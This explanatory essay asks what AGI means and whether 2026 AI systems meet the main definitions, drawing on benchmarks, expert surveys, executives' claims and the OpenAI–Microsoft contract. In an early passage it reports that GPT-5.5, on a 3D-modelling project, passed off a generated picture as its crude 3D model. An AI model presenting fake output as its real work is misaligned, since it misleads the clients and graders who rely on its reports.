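H is the freelancer's price for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest AI system that completes it. If no system does, A is infinite. Suppose two projects are priced at $200 and $600. If a machine completes the first for $50 but fails at the second, the total cost falls from $800 to $650, so autoflation is 19%. If the machine costs $250 for the first project, the freelancer is still cheaper and autoflation is zero. A machine that works better than the freelancer but costs more could count towards OpenAI's definition, but not towards high-level machine intelligence,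 which also requires the machine to be cheaper.

People still have to grade the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, supposedly showing its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

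### How long a task can a machine do?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in units of time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. Models tend to fail more often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, and calls this length the model's time horizon.

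Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 an AGI, reports that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. The article describes these figures as how long the model can work independently, which is a common misunderstanding. They measure how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

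The drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes makes sense given the shape of the curve, which has roughly this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. Astra's two figures imply that b is about 0.6. That slope is gentle, so requiring slightly higher reliability shortens the time horizon a lot. The same curve would put the 90% time horizon at about 18 minutes, but this is an extrapolation and may be well off.

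Which figure matters depends on how easily someone can catch the failures. A programmer can run a test suite in seconds and ask the model to try again, so a 50% success rate may be good enough, but a tax adviser may not learn of an error until the tax authorities find it. Failures also accumulate when nobody corrects them. A project with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only about a third of the time if the steps are independent.

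Time horizons don't seem to apply to work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. GDPval fits METR's pattern better, with the highest scores on tasks of under two hours. Astra's time horizon of 12 hours is therefore informative about software and similar tasks, but it doesn't mean that Astra can do half of all tasks that take a person 12 hours.

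### Newer tests, and one employer's verdict

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists two newer tests: AutomationBench under professional work and Agents' Last Exam under computer use.

| | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 53.6% |
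| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 48.7% |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but gained less than six points on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI used the best result from several thinking-time settings and lists no human scores. Astra's 41.4% puts it ahead of its rivals, but without human scores we can't tell whether it outperforms people, which is the charter's standard.

Epoch AI ran a test closer to Nilsson's idea, checking whether models could do its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context themselves, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A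 later round included newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

An article that misses a third of its requirements may be worth nothing until somebody fixes it, so a score of 65% doesn't necessarily make the model worth two-thirds of an employee. But if fixing the article takes an hour and writing it takes a week, the model has done most of the work. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are also a tiny sample of the economy. Still, this test includes the unclear instructions that GDPval mostly removed, and progress has been fast. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, the AI failed every task.

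### Work without a deliverable

Most of these tests end when the machine submits its work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that a machine could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that involves interacting with a client or a team. GDPval excludes work that relies on unwritten knowledge or conversation with colleagues.

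Responsibility is hard to test with a deliverable, because it largely concerns what happens after the work is delivered. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Testing it on a single deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, would not have revealed these problems. Some responsibility is legal, and a machine can't take that on by becoming more capable. In Suleyman's test, a human signs the contracts however well the machine negotiates them.

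Physical work is the most obvious omission. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, and a machine with perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index might be unable to do any of them. Whether this matters for OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the economy's value comes from manual jobs, and on whether "most" refers to hours or money.

Aguilera Briones argues that we can't judge whether AI meets the economic definitions without evidence that machines are actually replacing workers. This seems too strict for the charter's definition, since a machine may outperform people at a job that the law or customers reserve for humans. Replacement also doesn't show that machines do the work better. Companies replaced receptionists with recorded phone menus because the menus were cheaper, even though they were worse at the job. Capability tests are the right kind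 of evidence for whether machines outperform people, but they need to cover much more of the economy than they do now.

### 2047 or 2116?

The wording of these definitions has a large effect on when experts expect machines to meet them. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The median estimate was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median estimate for a 50% chance was 2116. The two 50% dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before.

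The two answers were 69 years apart. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The main difference between the questions was that one referred to "tasks" and the other to "occupations". An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly, and the answers should have been close together.

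Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well-defined, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a head teacher. Whatever the reason, the researchers can't have had a settled view of when machines will be able to do all human work, or the wording would have mattered much less. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same event in different ways can also shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

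In early 2026 they still described this as the most recent large survey of experts, so its answers predate most of the progress on the tests above. Prediction markets and models based on trends in compute now put AGI in the 2030s. The gap between those forecasts and 2047 is due partly to newer evidence and partly to forecasters using easier definitions, but it's impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each contributes.

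## Do the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI?

Some people think AGI arrived well before any of those dates. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote in a 2023 essay that it had already arrived. Others made the same claim in 2026 about different systems, using different definitions or sometimes none.

### The claims

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on generality alone. Language models learn by predicting the next word, but doing this well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. The models of 2023 could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. On this view, performance is separate from generality, so the first large language models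 could be general and still barely articulate.

People don't work this way. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models, which seems a fair answer, since a machine could become general by a different route from ours. The claim's weakness is that it sets no minimum level of performance. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models "Emerging AGI". They largely agreed with the essay about what those models could do, but not about whether that was enough to call them AGI without a qualifier.

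In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors made the stronger claim in the journal *Nature* that current AI has human-level intelligence. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or expertise in every field, because no person has either. Critics think such claims set the standard too low. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs endorses an essay by Edward Feser that rejects one group of academics' definition of intelligence as inadequate.

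Chen's argument applies to only some failures. Nobody expects a historian to know organic chemistry, so it would be unfair to disqualify a machine for a similar gap. But almost every historian can remember last week, and a machine that can't lacks something that human-level intelligence normally includes.

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the best-known claim that AGI has arrived. On when it arrived, he said "I think it might be about this model", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) has a more careful version of the claim, that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved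 AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he also said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the model before it or the model after it.

Brockman said he personally thinks "we're there", so headlines that he had declared AGI were not far wrong. But he did not say that Astra had passed any particular test, or that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) puts the charter's definition next to his remarks, which makes them sound more exact than they were. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares the "AGI era" to the smartphone era, which began with a phone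 that lacked most features of today's phones. It may take years to judge a claim about an era, but whether Astra is an AGI can be checked now, once somebody chooses a definition.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was blunter, writing "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and promising 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" on a podcast in March, and in 2024 he had expected AGI within five years if it meant passing almost every exam designed for people. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese article on what AGI's arrival would require, sets these statements beside Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's systems.

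Huang has an interest in selling chips, which doesn't make his claim wrong, but he gave readers no way to check it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which publishes a journal on AGI, tried to supply the missing evidence. For *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, it collected tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's day and looked for public results from Astra on each. It ran no tests itself.

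The list includes Turing's imitation game, IQ-style tests, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, ARC-AGI and METR's measure of task length, as well as Atari games, robot control, automated science and self-driving cars. Astra has no results on some of these, and for others the Society could cite only "prior GPT evidence". The Society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

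Astra's available scores were very uneven. It got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.2% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so Astra's scores don't show that it is twice as good at mathematics as at office work. Nearly everyone would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, while an experienced office worker might do well on AutomationBench. Astra's abilities are probably even more uneven than its raw scores, because it seems to be furthest ahead of people where the average person is weakest.

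The Society also pointed out that a system should be judged only on its own results. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Astra deserves credit for that help, but the discovery is not evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself. If a company could combine the best results of all its models, it could claim to have AGI by counting a chess program, a translator and a self-driving car together, although no single system could do all three jobs.

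The same rule applies to the "prior GPT evidence", though less strictly. If an older, weaker GPT model passed a conversation test, Astra would probably pass it too. Assuming that a weaker model can do what a stronger one did is much riskier.

### Ten tasks

Marcus judges Astra by a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks and odds of 10 to 1, with a deadline at the end of 2027. A machine would have to:

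- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and answer questions about it;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without making anything up;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check;
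- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

They think completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. The video games and the proofs are the obvious candidates, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof.

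Forrester, a research and consulting company, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, because a machine may fail only two tasks and so must complete at least one of the last three, which almost nobody alive could do. That standard is too high if AGI only has to match people. But Marcus and Brundage treated eight successes as evidence for generality, and a machine could be general without them. A low score is therefore weak evidence against AGI, though it is still a reasonable answer to someone who says AGI has arrived and offers no test.

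Marcus doesn't dismiss the model either. He wrote that "multiple reports suggest it is a genuine advance", in a passage that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also felt vindicated that the model builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had recommended for years.

### Two pioneers who disagree

Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. An AGI only has to match people, so the first remark is not really an objection. The second is harder to assess without a test for creativity. If we judge creativity by its products, OpenAI's internal model probably has some, because it solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Even if Goertzel is right about Astra, his criticism may not apply to the best AI of 2026.

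Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects for a different reason. He says a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. In his view, it would be more compact than humans and would have read far less, but it would learn and reason better.

Bach's objection doesn't apply to definitions based only on what a system can do, just as a doctor's licence doesn't depend on how many years she took to qualify. The objection matters a great deal if intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, because a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Chollet's formula also counts built-in knowledge, and evolution gave people a lot of it. The gap in efficiency is therefore probably smaller than Bach suggests, though people are very likely still more efficient.

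### What the mathematics shows

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, and OpenAI's model found that it can break down under certain conditions. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Brockman called it a sign that AI can generate new knowledge, according to 张 in *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识*. In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

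On these problems, AI systems went beyond what any person had managed alone, which shows that they can do more than repeat what people already know. This is much weaker evidence of generality, because AlphaGo was also better than everyone at a difficult game, Go, but could do nothing else.

Skill at mathematics is much weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person, as Chollet argued about chess. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A developer can have a model attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. Nobody can check a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with an employee in the same way.

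The comparison with AlphaGo is unfair in one respect, because AlphaGo could only play Go. Astra, which did well on FrontierMath, can also draft a tax return, format a contract and lay out a circuit board. This range is better evidence of generality than proving a more famous theorem would be.

The mathematics barely counts under some definitions. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 profile, so a model that solved all the remaining Millennium Problems would score no higher in that category. Being able to remember a conversation from the day before would raise its overall score more.

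### Verdicts by definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest public systems of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the evidence comes from slightly older models, because nobody has repeated every test on the newest ones.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None possible | Nobody can calculate the score exactly | A practical test and a pass mark |
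| Open-ended ability through language | Yes, since 2023 | Models attempt almost any task that people can put into words | Nothing |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people in most ARC-AGI-3 levels | Skills outside games; learning from much less data |
| "Emerging AGI" | Yes | Models at least match unskilled people on a wide range of mental tasks | Nothing |
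| "Competent AGI" | Not shown, but close | Excellent mathematics and code; work below Epoch AI's standard for employees | The level of the median skilled adult on most mental tasks |
| The ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories | Lasting memory; a profile of a current model |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | No | None of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard; the best published score on freelance projects is 15.8% | Reliability, and handling vague instructions |
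| All human tasks or jobs | No | No public system does manual work in general | Physical skill, and everything in the row above |
| Eight of ten difficult tasks | No | Marcus credits GPT-6 Astra with one or two | At least six more |

Current systems clearly meet only the two definitions that require breadth but set little or no minimum level of performance. Anyone can use either definition to defend the claim that AGI is already here, but they would have to accept that it was also here in 2023, which makes Astra's launch much less of a milestone.

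"Competent AGI" is the hardest level to judge. Forrester thinks that AGI has arrived at a barely competent level. This may be right, because Epoch AI's employees are probably better at their jobs than the median skilled adult. But the definition covers most mental tasks, and nobody has tested a current model across anything close to that range. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects a wider search to find failures. He told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would "eat [his] hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He didn't name an example of something it can't do, and examples have become harder to find.

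In early 2026, before Astra, Todd concluded that AI systems did not meet four definitions of AGI. He read OpenAI's charter as requiring that employers prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. The charter's word is "most", which is a weaker requirement, but the systems of December probably fail it too. Todd also wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation. That example dated quickly, as operating a computer was Astra's headline feature by September.

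Todd also responded to the claim that AI models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need the right software around them. He wrote that if nobody has built that software, nobody has built AGI. This is right for any definition based on what a system can do. It also means that new software around an existing model could be enough to produce AGI.

### Learning that lasts

Most judgments that the AI systems of 2026 are not AGI are based on four gaps in their abilities. The first is in learning from experience and retaining what they learn. Todd estimated that a model could do about a week of work before it ran out of context.

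GPT-5's zero for memory storage is the standard evidence for this gap, but it is weaker than it looks. *A Bad Definition of AGI* points out that the testers had switched off external tools, which made a zero unsurprising. The systems people use in late 2026 can keep notes. Brockman told Stratechery that writing things down had gone "unreasonably far". He thinks it is a detail whether a memory sits inside the model or in a "scratchpad", as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt.

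Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a model can save notes without becoming more skilled, and it is still an open question whether a model with good notes gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee does.

OpenAI's experience offers evidence both for and against. In 2026 its staff wrote detailed instructions to show their models how the company does things, and Brockman says a number of these now make Astra perform worse. He compares them to training wheels. Astra found better methods than the ones in the instructions, which counts in its favor. But a person who outgrows a rule can usually drop it without help, while this improvement came with a new model rather than from an old one learning as it worked.

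### Long tasks

Models can now finish some very long tasks, but not dependably, as the sharp drop in Astra's time horizon at higher reliability showed.

The gap is much smaller where a computer can check the work. About a month before a deadline on a chip called Jalapeño, OpenAI's engineers had to choose between studying the improvements their model had already made and letting it look for more. They let it continue without fully understanding its changes, because their verification tools could confirm that the design was still correct. When they read the changes afterwards, they found improvements from their own list that they would never have had time to make.

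A month of useful work is strong evidence against the idea that models inevitably go wrong over long periods. It doesn't show that a model could be trusted with a month of work in a field without such checks.

### Unclear goals

According to 吴, Astra's scores approach or exceed those of people when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, but Astra often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague. The scores fit this pattern but can't prove it, because the tests also differ in subject and difficulty. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the instructions were shortened. That is better evidence because only the instructions changed, though GPT-5 is now an old model.

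ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence on the other side, since Astra worked out the unstated goals of almost all its games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But the designers chose a goal for each game, and the player can discover it. Much human work has no hidden right answer. For example, a head teacher with a small surplus has to decide whether the school needs a music room more than a nurse, and can't discover the right choice by exploring.

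Even Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "0%", according to R&D World. Building Nvidia would be far too strict a test of AGI, since hardly any group of 100,000 people could do it either. Running an ordinary small business would be a fairer test, and the losses of the AI-run shop in San Francisco suggest that models are not yet good at that.

### Physical work

AI systems fall short most clearly in physical work, but this matters only for definitions of AGI that include it. No public AI system can pass the coffee test. Todd also listed making a sandwich and piloting a drone as tasks that AI systems fail.

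Machines do some physical jobs well. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they are narrow systems that can't do other physical tasks, such as carrying a suitcase upstairs. Astra contributes to physical work by designing things. People have used it to turn real rooms into 3D models and to design parts that a factory could make. Someone still has to make and fit the parts, so for now a general AI model can do more of an engineer's job than a plumber's.

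## Is the concept useful if nobody agrees on its definition?

For almost seven years, part of a multibillion-dollar deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the terms several times before they took AGI out of the deal.

### The Microsoft clause

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money but did not want to switch to building products, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement described an AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person. This is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter. A machine that did most jobs slightly better than people could meet the charter's definition without approaching "the skills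 of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

By late 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI stated on its website that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences would then cover only earlier technology. Half of the board were OpenAI executives: Brockman, the chief executive Sam Altman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide such a question but saw no legal obstacle. He thought there could be a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

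An agreement from 2023 apparently added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Neither account mentions a change in who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so presumably the board still did, with the same consequence for Microsoft's licences.

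The $100 billion came from the limits on investors' profits and had nothing to do with intelligence. A 2026 court order in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, FindLaw) gives Microsoft's limits as $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023, or $92 billion in total. The $60 billion limit was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If the threshold for AGI followed these limits, it would have risen by $12 billion that month regardless of any progress in AI.

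Profit is a poor sign of general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a mediocre ad-supported chatbot, while a machine as capable as any person might earn little if several competitors sold equivalent ones. But the profit condition did protect Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

In 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to OODA Loop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that reaching it was possible. Each side's opinion suited its own company, since a declaration would free OpenAI from part of its deal with Microsoft. Both sides may have been sincere. The financial condition could not settle the disagreement, because deciding whether a system has the "ability" to earn $100 billion requires a forecast.

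In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) did not name the experts or give their criteria. The new terms also made the decision less important. AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue share. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but those would expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its licence for models and products, including any AGI, until 2032. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement.

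In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not say what the definition was.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause with dates and a sum of money. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft's licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded, almost certainly correctly, that the clause was gone. The payments therefore no longer depend on who declares AGI. Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era" that September, but whether he was right did not affect how much OpenAI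 owed Microsoft.

Contracts can work with vague terms. Many require "reasonable notice", for example, and judges can look at how earlier courts interpreted it. No earlier court had interpreted "AGI", and the two companies wanted opposite interpretations. This is a good reason not to make payments depend on AGI, but a much weaker reason to stop using the word.

### An essentially contested concept?

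In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disagreeing about some concepts, however much evidence they have. He called these concepts "essentially contested", and democracy was one of his examples. Two people can agree on every fact about an election and still disagree about whether the country is democratic, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about minority rights. Both understand the word, but calling a country democratic is partly a way of praising it, and they disagree about what deserves the praise.

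Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence", and therefore "general intelligence", has several of the features Gallie described. The word expresses approval, it covers many separate abilities, and people revise its meaning when new cases appear. People on each side also know that others use the word differently. He concludes that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement.

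Gallie also required that rival users of a concept all trace their use of it to a shared example whose authority they accept, a condition Aguilera Briones leaves open. For democracy, that example was a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. The nearest equivalent for AGI is the human mind, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human minds are general, and Legg and Hutter designed a measure that makes no reference to humans. AGI therefore fits Gallie's description only in part.

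Many arguments about AGI are also shallower than the one about democracy. One test is to ask both sides to stop using the word and see what they still disagree about. If one person measures "most work" in hours and the other in wages, the argument ends once they notice. If they disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra can run a small shop, they can have it try. But they might also disagree about whether doing a job well matters more than being able to learn a new one, and no experiment can settle that. Gallie's idea applies only to this last disagreement, but that disagreement decides which definition to use.

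### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and 14 co-authors argue that AGI is a bad goal for research, whatever its uses elsewhere. They list six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. AI research already had all six, but they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
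|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they have the same goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers who say a model has "imagination" because it can link an object to its surroundings |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Universal intelligence, which doesn't ask which abilities are desirable |
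| Goal Lottery | Luck or money decides which goals researchers pursue | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality Debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off important decisions | A system for "any environment", which has no normal conditions to test it under |
| Normalized Exclusion | Experts and communities that AI affects have no say in its goals | OpenAI and Microsoft tying AGI to $100 billion in profits |

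"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for a shortcut that takes more work to fix later. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose AI assistant because it can do "anything", and nobody decides whether it will write letters, identify urgent cases or check doses. Each use needs a different test, and an error rate that is acceptable in letters could be fatal in dose checks. The hospital will eventually have to make these decisions, but by then its staff may rely on the assistant for all three.

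Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested concepts in general. They mention an argument that disagreement about "privacy" is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of a single general one, and to let more communities and disciplines help choose those goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that defining AGI better is not enough to justify keeping it as a research goal. They accept that Morris and colleagues' levels are a step towards a better definition. But one of their reasons is that the term has so much cultural significance that even a careful definition will encourage hype. The events of September 2026 support them. Huang announced that AGI had arrived but didn't define it, and the claim became headline news, even though careful definitions had existed for years.

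They also argue that people usually want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. This argument is less convincing, because medical researchers work on problems as different as malaria and hip replacements, and "health" still seems to work well as the name for their shared goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific is much better than their substitute for AGI. If the field insists on one overall goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI. Almost everyone would agree to it and mean something different, which is the first trap they describe, and OpenAI's mission already promises to benefit all of humanity. They reply that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. There are, but those methods work for particular people with particular needs, such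 as patients who need the right dose.

It is also hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the term "AGI" itself. Companies would chase benchmark scores and buy enormous amounts of computing power even if they called their goal something else. Dropping the term would probably do most to reduce the illusion of consensus, since people would have to describe what they are trying to build.

### Who writes the definition?

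Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, offers a way to judge definitions of AGI without deciding which is best. He uses five criteria to score how well each definition could settle a public dispute about AGI. He also asks who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check the result and who is allowed to change it. He compares a definition from an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but people have good reason to distrust it.

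He applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under those based on learning efficiency or psychological tests, and the result was unclear under economic definitions.

However, Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration himself. Another person might give different scores, and nobody has yet checked how different they would be. He admits this and calls for independent tests.

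The questions of who wrote a definition and who profits from it are more useful than the scores, because anyone can check the answers. In the Microsoft deal of 2023, OpenAI helped write the definition of AGI and stood to gain if AGI was declared. The decision apparently lay with OpenAI's own board, half of whose members were its executives. The independent panel of October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI. But the panel offered little protection, because the two companies could still change the contract by agreement, and six months later they agreed to make the panel irrelevant.

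These questions can show whose definition needs an outside check, but not that a definition is wrong. Most people who know enough to define AGI have something to gain from how it is defined, including critics whose reputations depend on AGI not having arrived.

### Clear from far away

Irving defended the concept in June 2026 by comparing it to a region whose borders seem clear from far away but become vague when you arrive. This vagueness does not show that the region was never there. The Alps, for example, are easy to see from a plane, and they exist even though a hiker in the foothills may not be able to say whether the next slope is part of them.

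People seem to disagree more about AGI as machines improve. In 2019, no existing system qualified as AGI under almost every definition, so people could use the word for years without noticing that they meant different things by it. By late 2026, systems had improved enough to meet some definitions but not others, which made the differences apparent.

The word "adult" is useful even though, outside the law, nobody can say exactly when a child becomes one. Irving's comparison is therefore a good reply to the argument that AGI means nothing because nobody can say exactly where it begins.

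But some regions on maps have turned out not to exist. For most of the nineteenth century, European maps of West Africa showed a long range called the Mountains of Kong, until a French expedition found that it wasn't there. The Alps are different because they have clear cases, such as Mont Blanc, which everybody agrees is a mountain. AGI has at least an imaginary clear case. If one machine could do every kind of mental and physical work, remember what it learned and pick up new skills as quickly as people do, hardly anyone would deny that it was an AGI. So the concept is probably more like the Alps than the Mountains of Kong.

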